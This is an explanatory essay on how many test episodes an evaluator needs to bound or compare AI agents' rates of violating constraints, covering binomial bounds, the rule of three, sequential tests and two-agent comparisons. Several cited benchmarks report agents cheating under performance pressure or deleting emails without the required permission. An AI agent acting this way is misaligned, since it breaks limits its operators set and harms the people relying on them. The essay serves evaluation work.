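# How many test episodes it takes to show that an AI agent rarely violates its constraints

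## Episodes, violations and the claims a test can support

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as running commands on a computer or steering a robot, and chooses each action based on the results of earlier ones. Developers and outside evaluators test whether agents follow rules, for example that a robot does not press too hard on what it handles or that an assistant does not delete files without permission. Usually, the evaluator runs the agent on many tasks, marks each run as clean or as a violation, and reports the share of violations. Engineers have long tested control software in much the same way, and the theory they developed for it, reliability testing, also applies to AI agents. If an agent breaks its rules in a third of its runs, a dozen runs will almost certainly include a violation. But if it breaks them once in ten thousand runs,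 a test of a few hundred runs will most likely record no violations, and the same test would quite often record none for an agent that breaks its rules ten times as often.

How many runs are enough depends on what counts as a run, what counts as a breach and what the evaluator wants to conclude.

### What gets counted

An episode is one complete run of an agent on one task. In the robot simulations of Safety-Gymnasium, a common test suite, an episode ends when the task terminates or after 1,000 steps. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) places language-model agents in a sandboxed computer with an office-like task and a performance target that gives them an incentive to cheat. Each episode ends when the agent declares the task complete or after 50 steps.

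A constraint is a stated limit on what the agent may do. To count violations, the evaluator also needs a rule for deciding whether an episode as a whole counts as a violation. For simulated robots, the rule often involves a budget. Each step has a cost, such as 1 if the robot is above a speed limit, and *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) counts a violation when the episode's total cost exceeds the budget. The violation rate is the probability that an episode drawn from a stated distribution of tasks contains a violation.

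Much of the research on training agents under constraints reports average cost rather than the violation rate. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for such training, defines the constraint in the standard way, requiring the *expected* total cost to stay below a threshold. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives an example with a budget of 25. An agent that incurs no cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten has an average cost of 10, well within the budget, but a violation rate of 10%. An average of 10 guarantees only that the violation rate is at most 40%, because if more than 40% of episodes had costs above 25, those episodes alone would push the average past 10.

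Tightening the rule raises an agent's violation rate even if the agent doesn't change. GS and colleagues ran one navigation agent for 10,000 episodes under each of nine combinations of small sensor and motor disturbances, then computed an upper bound on its failure rate, counting both violations and unfinished tasks as failures. The bound averaged 3.3% with a budget of 100, 19.9% with a budget of 50, and 47.5% with a budget of 25, which the agent's developers had used in training. At very loose budgets the bound settles near 1%, which comes from unfinished tasks alone, so violations account for nearly all of the rise.

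The number of violations also depends on how long a breach must last to count. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for robots that act on camera images and written instructions, counts an episode as a violation if a single step breaks a limit. For limits on force, the median violating episode is over the limit for under 2% of its steps. A rule that allowed up to 2% of steps over the limit would therefore clear more than half of these episodes.

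When a constraint is ethical or legal, someone has to judge whether a run violated it. Li and colleagues have a panel of language models score each run from 0 (legitimate) to 5 (systemic fraud, for instance), and they count a median score of 3 or more as a violation. By this rule, Llama-4-Maverick does better than GPT-5.5, with violations in 16.2% of runs against 21.2%. Yet its average score is more than twice as high, 1.68 against 0.71, because many of its runs receive low but nonzero scores for things like negligence. The published averages show that a cut-off of 1 would reverse the order, since at least 39% of Llama-4-Maverick's runs would then count as violations and at most 29% of GPT-5.5's. More generally, Kaur's *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) argues that a harm rate depends on the model, the scoring rule and how the tests are chosen and run, so a stricter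 judge produces a higher rate for the same model.

The unit of counting can change unnoticed, just as the rule can. Kaur cites Anthropic's published report on its Claude 2 model, for which evaluators sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and found that four prompts produced at least one harmful response. Four in 328 is a rate per prompt. Users receive individual responses, but nobody can calculate the rate per response from the published numbers. Each of the five responses was a chance for the prompt to count as a failure, just as each step of an episode is a chance for the episode to count as a violation.

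### From steps to episodes

Suppose that one bad step makes a violation, and that every step has the same probability p of being bad, whatever came before. An episode of K steps stays clean only if all K steps are clean, which has probability (1 − p)^K. The violation rate per episode is then

1 − (1 − p)^K.

With p at one in a thousand and K at 50, this comes to 1 − 0.999^50, or 4.9%. If the same agent works for 1,000 steps, the rate is 63%. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a NASA paper, Butler and Finelli solve the formula for p instead. If a control program handles ten inputs a second and may fail on at most one ten-hour flight in a billion, its failure probability per input can be at most about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵.

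The weak point is the assumption that p is constant. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) allows a rough check because it reports results for the same scenarios with a limit of four turns and with a limit of ten. For failures that build up over a long task, the unsafe rate rose from 62.9% with the four-turn limit to 80.0% with the ten-turn limit. If every episode used all its turns and every turn were equally risky, the four-turn rate would imply a ten-turn rate of about 92%. One likely reason the observed rate was lower is that some scenarios are riskier than others. The riskier ones tend to produce failures early, so those that remain safe after four turns are less risky than average.

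The same problem arises in work on agents' ordinary failures. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a human would need to do the task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, reports that Ord has since withdrawn this idea in favour of a risk that declines as the task goes on. Zhao doubts that the data can show this either, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant risk, can produce the same declining curve. In each of Zhao's four experiments, two open models did the same first steps less accurately, on average, when those steps were part of a longer task than when they were part of a shorter one.

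Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured violations rather than mistakes in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*. They gave agents a constraint, such as asking before deleting any email, let a harmless conversation run on, and then resumed the task. GPT-5.5 completed the task in breach of the constraint in 1.0% of runs when the conversation was short and 12.4% when it was long. Restating the constraint after the long conversation brought the rate back to 1.0%. Shen and colleagues also prove a version of the formula that does not assume independence. If each opportunity carries a risk of at least ε, given a clean history so far, then the rate over n opportunities is at least 1 − (1 − ε)^n. Likewise, if each risk is at most ε, the rate is at most 1 − (1 − ε)^n, but an evaluator has to know the risk at the worst step to use this upper bound. The formula is good for converting a target from one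 unit to another, but it is risky for predicting the rate of long episodes from short ones. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, such a prediction would have missed most of the risk in long conversations.

### Independent episodes, confidence and two kinds of error

Most calculations of test size treat whole episodes as independent, each with the same probability r of containing a violation. The number of episodes that contain a violation, out of n, then follows the binomial distribution. The probability of exactly k such episodes is C(n, k) r^k (1 − r)^(n − k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k episodes out of n. The probability of none is (1 − r)^n.

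The binomial model allows some tasks to be riskier than others. Suppose one task in a hundred always leads to a violation and the rest never do. If the evaluator draws a new task at random for each episode, the violation rate is 1% and the count is binomial. Running the one dangerous task ten times gives ten violations but only as much information as a single draw. GS and colleagues try to meet the assumption that episodes are independent by drawing a new starting state and new noise for each episode and resetting the simulator in between. A fixed list of scenarios meets this assumption less well. Li and colleagues run 40 scenarios in two wordings each, and they compute their margins of error from the 40 scenarios rather than the 80 runs because related episodes provide less information than the same number of independent ones.

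The evaluator can use the count to compute an upper confidence bound on the rate. The "95%" in a 95% bound describes the method. If many evaluators each tested the same agent on fresh episodes and computed a 95% bound, no more than about one in twenty would get a bound below the true rate. This doesn't mean that the agent is 95% reliable, or that there is a 95% probability that its rate lies below a particular bound, which would depend on how plausible the various rates were before the test. GS and colleagues pass an agent when its 90% upper confidence bound is 5% or less. The 5% is the target rate, the most failure the agent's user will accept, while the 90% limits how often luck will mislead the evaluator.

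A pass-or-fail test can falsely accept an agent whose true violation rate is above the target or falsely reject one whose true rate is below it. Suppose the target is one violation in 2,000 episodes and the evaluator passes any agent that completes 520 episodes without a violation, 520 being the number of harmful prompts in AdvBench. By Kaur's figures, an agent that violates once in 1,000 episodes, twice the target rate, has a 59% chance of passing, while an agent that violates once in 10,000 has about a 5% chance of failing. If the evaluator allowed one violation, the better agent's chance of failing would drop to 0.1%, but the worse agent's chance of passing would rise to 90%, so reducing both errors requires more episodes.

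If an evaluator passes an agent only when the 95% upper bound on its violation rate is below the target, an agent that misses the target has at most a 5% chance of passing, however short the test. But a shorter test wrongly rejects more agents that meet the target. With 520 episodes and a target of one in 2,000, no agent could pass, because even a test with no violations gives an upper bound of 0.57%, more than ten times the target.

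### Four claims

People may cite a safety benchmark to support any of four conclusions, and evidence for one often does not support the next.

The narrowest claim a test can support is that this agent's violation rate is below a stated limit. Supporting it requires a fixed agent, a fixed rule, a stated distribution of tasks and enough episodes. Li and colleagues found no violations in 80 runs of Claude Opus 4.7 on their benchmark, and derived an upper limit of 8.8% on the chance that a further scenario of the same kind would produce a violation.

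Comparing how often two agents violate a rule involves two unknown rates. Both agents must be tested on the same distribution of tasks under the same rule, and at least one must violate it often enough for a difference to show. If both agents complete the same number of episodes without a violation, an evaluator cannot tell which has the lower rate. The comparison also usually requires far more episodes than testing one agent against a fixed limit. Kaur calculates that 299 prompts without a harmful response are enough to keep false acceptance below 5% for a model with a harm rate of 1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that one model's harm rate is half another's 1% rate, an evaluator needs about 3,679 prompts for each model.

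A developer may want to make the broader claim that a training method yields agents with lower violation rates. Training involves chance, so two runs of one method can produce agents that behave differently. The sample size for this claim is therefore the number of training runs, and testing each agent on more episodes doesn't increase it. GS and colleagues tested each agent on 10,000 episodes per condition but trained only one agent per method for each environment. Their results estimate those agents' violation rates precisely but don't show whether the methods would rank in the same order after a second round of training. Tetteh and Fleming compared five training algorithms, with between one and four runs for each result. Li and colleagues state that their benchmark does not support causal claims about training.

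The claim that matters most to the public is that violations will be rare in real use. Supporting it requires a bound on the agent's own violation rate and some reason to think that the test tasks represent the tasks in use, but it does not require the claim about training methods. Kaur gives a simple version of the argument. If harm occurs only on a type of task that users bring all the time but the test almost never includes, a test record with no violations is compatible with harm in nearly every real episode. A test can also overstate the rate in real use. Li and colleagues built their scenarios to put agents under pressure, and they decline to treat their results as incident rates in deployment. An agent that cheats in a fifth of such scenarios may cheat far less often in ordinary work.

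## How many clean episodes bound one agent's violation rate

An evaluator can turn the probability of a clean record, (1 − r)^n, into a test by choosing a target rate and requiring a record so long that an agent at the target would rarely produce it. With a target of 1% and a 5% limit on false acceptance, n has to satisfy

0.99^n ≤ 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1, so the test needs 299 clean episodes. Agents with violation rates above 1% are even less likely to complete 299 episodes without a violation, so the 5% limit holds for them too.

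The table gives the number of clean episodes needed for other targets. A target violation rate ten times lower takes ten times as many episodes, but raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% takes only about 50% more.

| Target rate | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 23,025 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

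A shorter clean record is weak evidence. According to Kaur's figures, a model that causes harm on average once in 10,000 prompts has an 81% chance of a clean record over 2,100 prompts and a 37% chance over 10,000.

The 95% column has a simple approximation. When r is small, ln(1 − r) is close to −r, and ln 0.05 is −2.996, so the condition becomes approximately n × r ≥ 3. The evaluator therefore needs about 3/r clean episodes to show a rate below r, and n clean episodes give an upper confidence bound of about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, provided they have more than 30 patients. The rule gives 10% at 30 patients, where the exact formula gives 9.5%, and 30% at ten patients, where the exact formula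 gives 26%.

Drug regulators use the rule too. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, official guidance tells companies to apply 3/n when a side effect never appeared in trials and doctors reported it only after approval. Reading the result as an estimate can make the side effect look more common than it is. The bound is the highest rate that is plausible given the data, so 100 clean episodes are no reason to think that an agent's rate is 3%. The rule also applies to subgroups, each with its own n. If 3,000 clean episodes cover ten types of task equally, the bound is 0.1% for the mixture but 1% for any one type.

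Christensen, Varshosaz and Pardo (2025), in *ProbTest*, built this calculation into a software testing tool and tried it on small agents trained by trial and error. In one simulation, an agent crosses a frozen lake with holes, and the ice is so slippery that it moves in its chosen direction only a third of the time. The agent was required to fall into a hole in at most 1% of runs, so the tool ran each agent up to 299 times and failed it at the first fall. For limits of 0.1%, including one on falling off a cliff, the tool used up to 2,995 runs. To check the tool, the researchers estimated each agent's actual rate from 100,000 runs and repeated the whole test 100 times.

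An agent that fell into a hole in 1.2% of runs failed 99 of the 100 tests, where the formula predicts about 97. Agents that fell off the cliff in 0.7% of runs, seven times the limit, failed every test. The experiment confirms that the test catches bad agents as often as it should, but it doesn't show how often good agents fail, because none of the lake agents had a measured fall rate between 0.1% and 1%. Christensen and colleagues misread the confidence level when they write that the requirement holds with 95% probability after a clean test.

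### When the record contains violations

One violation doesn't make a test worthless. For k violations in n episodes, the 95% upper bound is the rate r at which k or fewer violations would have a probability of exactly 5%:

Σ C(n, j) r^j (1 − r)^(n − j) = 0.05, summing over j from 0 to k.

This is the Clopper-Pearson bound, named after the statisticians who published it in 1934. Software usually computes it as the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k. When k = 0, the sum has a single term and the bound reduces to 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is the zero-violation formula solved for r. One violation in 299 episodes raises the bound from 1.0% to 1.6%.

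Many published error bars come from a different formula, which treats the observed rate r̂ as if it followed a bell curve and reports r̂ ± 1.96 √(r̂(1 − r̂)/n). With no violations, r̂ and the square root are both zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0% however many episodes were run. An agent with a true rate of 1% has a 37% chance of completing 100 episodes without a violation, and the formula's upper bound is then too low. For that agent, an upper bound meant to hold 95% of the time would hold only 63% of the time. The bootstrap, which measures uncertainty by drawing new samples from the observed episodes, has the same defect, because if those episodes contain no violations, neither do the new samples.

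*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested 95% intervals from the bell-curve formula on simulated benchmark results. With 100 questions, the intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. That figure is an average over true rates spread evenly from 0% to 100%. The formula works well for most of those rates, so the average understates how often the intervals miss true rates near zero.

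Bowyer and colleagues recommend either Bayesian intervals or the approximate Wilson interval, and they consider Clopper-Pearson too wide. That seems right for measuring a model's accuracy, but a safety test needs its error limit to hold at the target rate itself. Under the one-sided 95% Wilson bound, an agent would meet a 1% target after 268 clean episodes, yet an agent whose rate is exactly 1% has a 6.8% chance of completing that many without a violation. With Clopper-Pearson, the chance of wrongly passing such an agent never exceeds 5%, and GS and colleagues chose it for certifying agents because that guarantee holds for every rate and every number of episodes.

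Showing with 90% confidence that an agent's failure rate is below 5% takes about 45 episodes if none fails, 77 if one fails, 105 if two fail and 132 if three fail. The number needed grows quickly as the observed failure rate approaches the limit. With 100 failures, it is 2,275 episodes, an observed rate of 4.4%. A limit of 1% at 95% confidence takes 299 episodes with no failures, rather than 45, mainly because the limit is five times stricter and partly because the confidence is higher.

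Because these failures include unfinished tasks, a pass bounds the violation rate only indirectly. One of the agents, a simulated four-legged robot, had no violations in 10,000 episodes but left 81 tasks unfinished. GS and colleagues report an upper bound of 1.04% on its failure rate and 0.04% on its violation rate. An operator who cares about both unfinished tasks and violations can use the 1.04% bound, but for a claim about constraints alone, that bound is 26 times too high in this case.

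### Good agents that fail

Good agents often fail the 299-episode test. An agent with a violation rate of 0.5%, half the target, passes with probability 0.995^299, or about 22%. To pass 95% of the time, an agent needs a rate r that satisfies (1 − r)^299 = 0.95. This gives r = 0.017%, or one violation in about 5,800 episodes, which is some 58 times lower than the target. A developer whose agent fails has therefore learned little about whether it meets the target.

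Allowing a few violations makes an agent whose true violation rate is below the target more likely to pass, but it requires more episodes. Each plan in the table has at most a 5% chance of accepting an agent whose true violation rate is above the 1% target.

| Violations allowed | Episodes | Chance that an agent at 0.5% passes | Chance that an agent at 0.1% passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
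| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% |
| 3 | 773 | 46% | 99% |

If an agent's violation rate is a tenth of the target, 628 episodes are plenty. An agent with half the target rate needs far more, and has roughly an 82% chance of passing with about 1,940 episodes and up to 12 violations allowed. The test length therefore depends on both the target and how far below it the developer believes the agent's rate to be.

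The evaluator has to choose the plan before the test starts. Someone who plans for 299 episodes, sees one violation and then extends the test to 473 gives the agent two chances to pass, so an agent with a violation rate of exactly 1% passes 7.6% of the time.

### Looking at the results along the way

Evaluators are strongly tempted to extend a test because episodes cost money. GS and colleagues suggest starting small and adding episodes only while certification still looks feasible. Suppose an evaluator follows this advice with their numbers, checking the ordinary bound after 45, 77, 105 and 132 episodes and stopping at the first pass. An agent with a true failure rate of 5% would pass about 20% of the time instead of 10%. More checks would raise the pass rate further.

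Methods for stopping early without this penalty go back to the statistician Abraham Wald, who published his sequential test in 1945. The test compares two violation rates, such as 1% and 0.1%. After each episode, the evaluator updates the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the record so far at a rate of 1% divided by its probability at 0.1%. A clean episode multiplies the ratio by 0.99/0.999, or about 0.991, and a violation multiplies it by 10. The agent passes when the ratio falls to 1/19 and fails when it rises to 19, which keeps the chance of each error at about 5%. The test takes roughly 400 episodes on average to reach a verdict on an agent with a rate of 0.1%, while a fixed plan needs 628 to pass such an agent at least 95% of the time.

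Wald's test still requires the evaluator to follow a stopping rule set in advance. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), a paper on certifying systems built from several agents, points to newer methods that stay valid whenever and for whatever reason the evaluator stops. They are easiest to understand as gambling. The evaluator starts with one imaginary dollar and, before every episode, bets that it will be clean, at odds that would be fair if the violation rate were exactly 1%. One such bet multiplies the money by 0.999/0.99 after a clean episode and by 0.1 after a violation. For an agent at 1%, the average multiplier is

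0.99 × (0.999/0.99) + 0.01 × 0.1 = 1,

and for a worse agent it is below 1. Nobody can expect to make money by betting on a bad agent. By a theorem of the mathematician Jean Ville, the chance that the money in such a game *ever* reaches 20 times the original stake is at most one in 20. The evaluator can therefore look at the total after every episode and pass the agent as soon as it reaches 20 dollars, and false acceptance stays at or below 5%.

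This freedom requires relatively few extra episodes. With no violations, the evaluator's money reaches 20 dollars after 332 episodes, 33 more than the ordinary test requires. With one violation, the agent needs 587 episodes, compared with 473 under the fixed plan. The ordinary test is an extreme case of the same game, in which the evaluator bets everything on every episode. The money then passes 20 dollars after 299 clean episodes, but a single violation reduces it to zero.

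With the multipliers above, the evaluator's money is one divided by Wald's ratio. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* proves that the best possible bet reproduces Wald's test exactly, so betting is as efficient as Wald's test if the agent's true violation rate is the one the bet assumes. The betting argument also works when episodes aren't independent, as long as a bad agent's risk of a violation in each episode, given everything that happened before, is at least 1%.

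Another approach is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals, one after each episode, that all contain the true rate together with probability at least 95%. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives a simple construction that divides the total error allowance δ among the intervals. The nth interval gets δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²), and these shares add up to δ even over infinitely many episodes. The interval after n episodes extends √(ln(2/δₙ)/(2n)) on either side of the observed rate. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) applies a related sequence to how often a language model's answers are hallucinated. A prompt passes once the whole interval lies below the limit and fails once it all lies above.

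These intervals work better for common failures than for rare ones. Their width comes from an inequality that allows for as much random variation as a 50% violation rate would produce, but a rate near zero produces far less. Showing that an agent's rate is below 1% takes about 139,000 clean episodes with the simple construction, over 400 times as many as with the bets.

### Repairs and repeated attempts

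Developers usually respond to a violation by changing the agent and testing it again. Software engineers have long asked how much the tests run before such a change still count. Littlewood (2000) argues in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that there is no limit to how much harm a bad repair can do, and that nothing in the record before the repair rules one out. Models that extrapolate from a program's improvement over many repairs mostly assume that every repair works. For safety-critical software, he concludes, the cautious course is to treat the repaired program as new and count only its failure-free operation since the last repair. This advice also applies to AI agents, where the repair may be further training that also changes behaviour on unrelated tasks.

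Restarting the count after a violation is necessary but not sufficient. Suppose a developer repairs the agent after each violation, restarts the count and stops at 299 clean episodes in a row, but the repairs do nothing and the violation rate stays at 1%. Each restart gives the agent another 5% chance of passing, so it is certain to pass eventually. On average, this takes about 1,900 episodes and 19 repairs. The final record looks the same as that of an agent that passed on the first attempt.

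The evaluator can prevent this by dividing the 5% among the attempts. If the first attempt gets 2.5% and each later attempt gets half as much as the one before, the total never exceeds 5%, however many repairs follow. For a target of 1%, the agent needs 368 clean episodes to pass at the first attempt, 437 at the second and 505 at the third. Each further attempt adds only about 69 episodes. The tasks have to be new each time, because an agent trained on the tasks it failed may have learned only those.

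Publishing only the best of several runs also makes a clean result weaker evidence, even if the agent isn't repaired between runs. If an agent whose violation rate is exactly the target has a 5% chance of a clean run, its chance of at least one clean run in m attempts is 1 − 0.95^m, which is 23% for five attempts, 40% for ten and just over half for 14. The same arithmetic applies when a developer tests several versions of an agent and publishes the cleanest result. Readers can't correct for this without knowing how many runs there were.

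Someone who plans ten runs and wants to report the best can restore the 5% limit by requiring 528 clean episodes in each run instead of 299. GS and colleagues similarly divide their 10% error allowance by nine, the number of disturbance combinations they test, so that all the bounds hold together with 90% confidence. For 10,000 episodes without a violation, this raises the bound from 0.02% to 0.04%. When all the runs test the same unchanged agent, pooling them is better. Ten runs of 299 episodes then make a single test of 2,990, and the Clopper-Pearson bound applies to the total count.

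### Failure rates near one in a billion

Testing is feasible for moderate targets. Littlewood mentions the software that shuts down Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor. The software was allowed at most one failure in 1,000 demands. By the formula, showing this at 95% confidence takes 2,995 failure-free demands, and engineers did run extensive statistical tests on the software.

Aircraft control software has to meet much stricter limits. Butler and Finelli use a limit of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, which at a constant failure rate means an average time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. They imagine a life test, in which engineers run copies of the system under real conditions until one fails. The expected length of the test is the average time to failure divided by the number of copies, which is 1,141,550 years with one copy and still 114 years with 10,000 copies.

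Even these figures are too low for a convincing test. Butler and Finelli point out that stopping at the first failure leaves large chances of both false acceptance and false rejection. By the rule of three, showing the required rate at 95% confidence would take a failure-free test three times as long as the average time to failure, or about 340 years with 10,000 copies. Butler and Finelli add that fault-tolerant systems are so expensive that a test rarely includes more than ten copies.

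Testing is less impractical when a system receives few inputs and engineers can test it much faster than real time. For a system that gets one input a day and takes a tenth of a second to test per input, Butler and Finelli calculate an expected test time of 1.3 years. They warn that such systems usually need longer to process each input, and that checking the answer often takes longer than producing it.

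A software agent in a simulator is also much cheaper to copy than a flight computer. A target of one violation in a billion episodes requires three billion clean episodes. If each took a minute, 10,000 copies running continuously would finish in about seven months. But the evaluator would also need three billion independent tasks that represent real use, and a scoring method that almost never misses a violation.

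## How many episodes show that one agent violates less often than another

Suppose two agents complete 1,000 episodes each, and agent A has three violations while agent B has nine. If both had the same violation rate, each of the 12 violations would have been equally likely to come from either agent, like a coin toss. Twelve tosses give three or fewer heads 7.3% of the time, so this result is only weak evidence that A violates less often. The same counts would be just as weak if each agent had completed 100,000 episodes, because the calculation doesn't use the number of episodes.

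### Counting violations instead of episodes

The coin argument is a case of the conditional binomial test. Pandey, Dang and colleagues (2020), in *Breaking hypothesis testing for failure rates*, derive it for Microsoft's Azure cloud service, where engineers want to know whether a software update makes machines fail more often. When violations are rare, the number in n episodes roughly follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare independent events, with a mean of n times the violation rate. For two agents with rates pA and pB, the total is also Poisson, with mean n(pA + pB). Take the probability that A has j violations and B has K − j, and divide it by the probability of K violations in total. The number of episodes cancels, which leaves

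C(K, j) s^j (1 − s)^(K − j), where s = pA / (pA + pB).

Given K violations in total, the number by A follows a binomial distribution, and s is A's expected share. If the two rates are equal, s is 1/2 whatever the common rate is, so the evaluator doesn't need to know that rate. The test's p-value is the probability of a split at least as lopsided as the observed one if the rates are equal. A one-sided test counts only splits that favour A, while a two-sided test counts splits that favour either agent.

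If A has no violations and B has K, the one-sided p-value is (1/2)^K. It falls below 5% when B has at least five violations, since (1/2)^4 is 6.25% and (1/2)^5 is 3.1%. A two-sided test doubles these p-values, so it requires six. However many episodes A completes without a violation, the test can't show that A's rate is lower than B's until B has five or six violations. If B's true rate is 1%, B needs about 670 episodes for an 80% chance of at least five violations.

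*Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) uses the same arithmetic for models that had no violations in the control condition. It gives the two-sided p-value as 2/2^m, where m is the number of clusters of related episodes that contain a violation. Twenty violations in three clusters would give a p-value of 25%. For two of the models, the paper relies on repeat experiments instead.

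When the agents complete different numbers of episodes, A's expected share of the violations under equal rates is nA/(nA + nB). Suppose the old version of an agent has completed 10,000 episodes and the new one has completed 1,000 without a violation. The new version's expected share is 1/11, so the chance that all K violations came from the old version is (10/11)^K, which falls below 5% once the old version has 32 violations. At that rate, the new version would have had about 3.2 violations in its 1,000 episodes, close to the three in the rule of three. When one agent has a very long record, its rate is in effect known, and the comparison only tests whether the other agent's rate is below it.

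### The cost of detecting a difference

The evaluator also needs enough power, which is the probability that the test detects a difference of a stated size when it exists. The usual approximation for the number of episodes per agent is

n = (zα + zβ)² × [pA(1 − pA) + pB(1 − pB)] / (pB − pA)².

For a one-sided 5% test with 80% power, zα is 1.645 and zβ is 0.842, so the first factor is 6.18. With rates of 0.5% and 1%, the bracket is 0.014875 and the squared difference is 0.000025. This gives Kaur's figure of 3,679 episodes per agent. A two-sided test would need about 4,670. A one-sided test that guarantees a false positive rate below 5%, rather than only approximating that limit, would need about a tenth more than 3,679.

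On average, 3,679 episodes per agent produce 55 violations in total. If both rates are ten times lower, the formula gives about 37,000 episodes per agent and still some 55 violations. For small rates the total simplifies to

K ≈ 6.18 × [(pB + pA) / (pB − pA)]²,

which depends only on the ratio of the two rates.

| A's rate compared with B's | Violations in total | Episodes per agent if B's rate is 1% | Episodes per agent if B's rate is 0.1% |
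|---|---|---|---|
| 10% lower | 2,200 | 116,000 | 1,170,000 |
| 25% lower | 300 | 17,200 | 173,000 |
| 50% lower | 55 | 3,700 | 37,000 |
| 80% lower | 14 | 1,150 | 11,600 |

Large differences take far fewer episodes to detect. If A's rate is a tenth of B's, A's expected share of the violations is 1/11. With eight violations in total, the one-sided test is significant in A's favour if A has none or one, which happens 84% of the time. With rates of 0.1% and 1%, about 730 episodes per agent produce eight violations on average. Because some tests will produce fewer, the evaluator should plan for about 920 episodes per agent to have an 80% chance overall of detecting the difference.

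Kaur describes a 50% reduction as the improvement that safety reports most commonly claim. Showing such a reduction takes 3,700 episodes per agent, or about 7,400 in all. Bounding one agent's rate below 1% takes only 299 episodes if all are clean, but a fairer comparison is with the roughly 1,900 episodes that give an agent at 0.5% about the same 80% chance of passing. Comparing two agents takes nearly four times as many because the second agent's rate is also unknown.

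Medical trials need similarly large numbers of events. *The feasibility of pragmatic influenza vaccine randomized controlled real-world trials* concludes that a trial would need at least 200,000 people, and an event that happens to at least 1.5% of them, to have 80% power to detect that a new vaccine prevents 10% more cases than the standard one. That is about 2,850 events, more than in the table because the test has a stricter error limit of 2.5%.

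Repeating a whole benchmark has the same problem when the gap is small. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) measured how much agents' scores vary from run to run and calculated that detecting a gain of two percentage points takes about nine runs per agent, while detecting a gain of one point takes four times as many, 36. If both agents have violation rates below 1%, the gap between them is less than one point, although their scores also vary less.

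Evaluators can sometimes use fewer episodes by leaving out violations that an update to the agent couldn't have affected. *More efficient, smaller multicancer screening trials* explains that when events are rare, the variance of the difference between two counts is roughly the total number of events, so cancer deaths that screening couldn't have prevented add only noise. Suppose an update halves an agent's rate of unauthorised file deletions from 1% to 0.5%, and the agent also commits other violations in 1% of episodes. Counting deletions alone takes 3,700 episodes per agent, and counting everything takes about 8,500. But counting only deletions would miss any new kind of violation that the update introduced, so it can't support a claim about violations in general.

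### How much lower, and "no worse than"

A statistically significant difference may still be small. To estimate how large it could be, the evaluator computes a confidence interval for s, A's share of the violations, and converts each end to a ratio of violation rates, pA/pB. With equal numbers of episodes, this ratio is s/(1 − s). *Confidence interval estimation for vaccine efficacy against COVID-19* uses the same conversion and defines efficacy as one minus the ratio.

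If A has 10 violations and B has 20, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for A's share of the violations runs from 17% to 53%. The corresponding interval for the ratio of A's violation rate to B's is 0.21 to 1.12, so A might violate about a fifth as often as B or slightly more often than B. The one-sided p-value is 4.9% and the two-sided p-value is 9.9%. An evaluator who chooses between the two tests after seeing the data can therefore make a result that isn't significant at the 5% level appear significant.

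If agent A has no violations and agent B has six, the upper end of the interval for the ratio of A's rate to B's is 0.85. This shows that A's rate is lower, but the reduction could be as small as 15%. Showing in a one-sided test that A's rate is less than half of B's takes eight violations by B and none by A. If A's rate were exactly half of B's, each violation would have a 1/3 chance of being A's, so the chance that all eight were B's would be (2/3)^8, or 3.9%. Showing that A's rate is less than a tenth of B's takes 32 violations by B and none by A.

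Software can give a p-value and a confidence interval that disagree. Fay and Hunsberger (2019), in *Practical Valid Inferences for the Two-Sample Binomial Problem*, compare 7 events among 262 people with 30 among 494. They use a common version of Fisher's exact test, which is the counterpart of the conditional binomial test for counts out of a fixed number. The test rejects equal rates with a p-value just under 5%, but the matching 95% interval for the odds ratio includes 1, the value for equal rates. The odds ratio is close to the ratio of rates when both rates are small. Fay and Hunsberger recommend intervals that limit the error separately at each end, because these support a statement about which rate is lower.

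Developers who update an agent often want to claim only that the new version is no worse. A finding of no significant difference doesn't establish this, because a test in which neither version commits a violation will always give that result. The evaluator has to choose a margin M in advance and reject the hypothesis that the new version's rate is at least M times the old one's. If its rate were exactly M times the old one's, the new version's expected share of the violations would be M/(1 + M). If the two rates are equal at 1%, a margin of 2 requires about 52 violations across both versions, or 2,600 episodes per version, for 80% power. A margin of 1.5 requires 7,500 episodes per version, and a margin of 1.25 requires 25,000.

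Testing against a margin stated as a difference can take far fewer episodes. If the new version completes 299 episodes without a violation, then with 95% confidence its rate is below 1%, and so no more than one percentage point above the old rate, whatever the old rate is. But if the old rate is 0.01%, this margin would allow a hundredfold increase.

A margin can also make a test of improvement stricter. *A platform trial design for preventive vaccines against Marburg virus* requires evidence that a vaccine prevents more than 30% of cases, and estimates about 90% power if it really prevents 60%. The main analysis happens after 150 cases, however many participants that requires. Agent evaluators could copy this design by running two agents side by side until they reach a planned number of violations. They would then have the planned power even if they guessed the violation rates wrong, but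 they couldn't know in advance how many episodes they would need to run.

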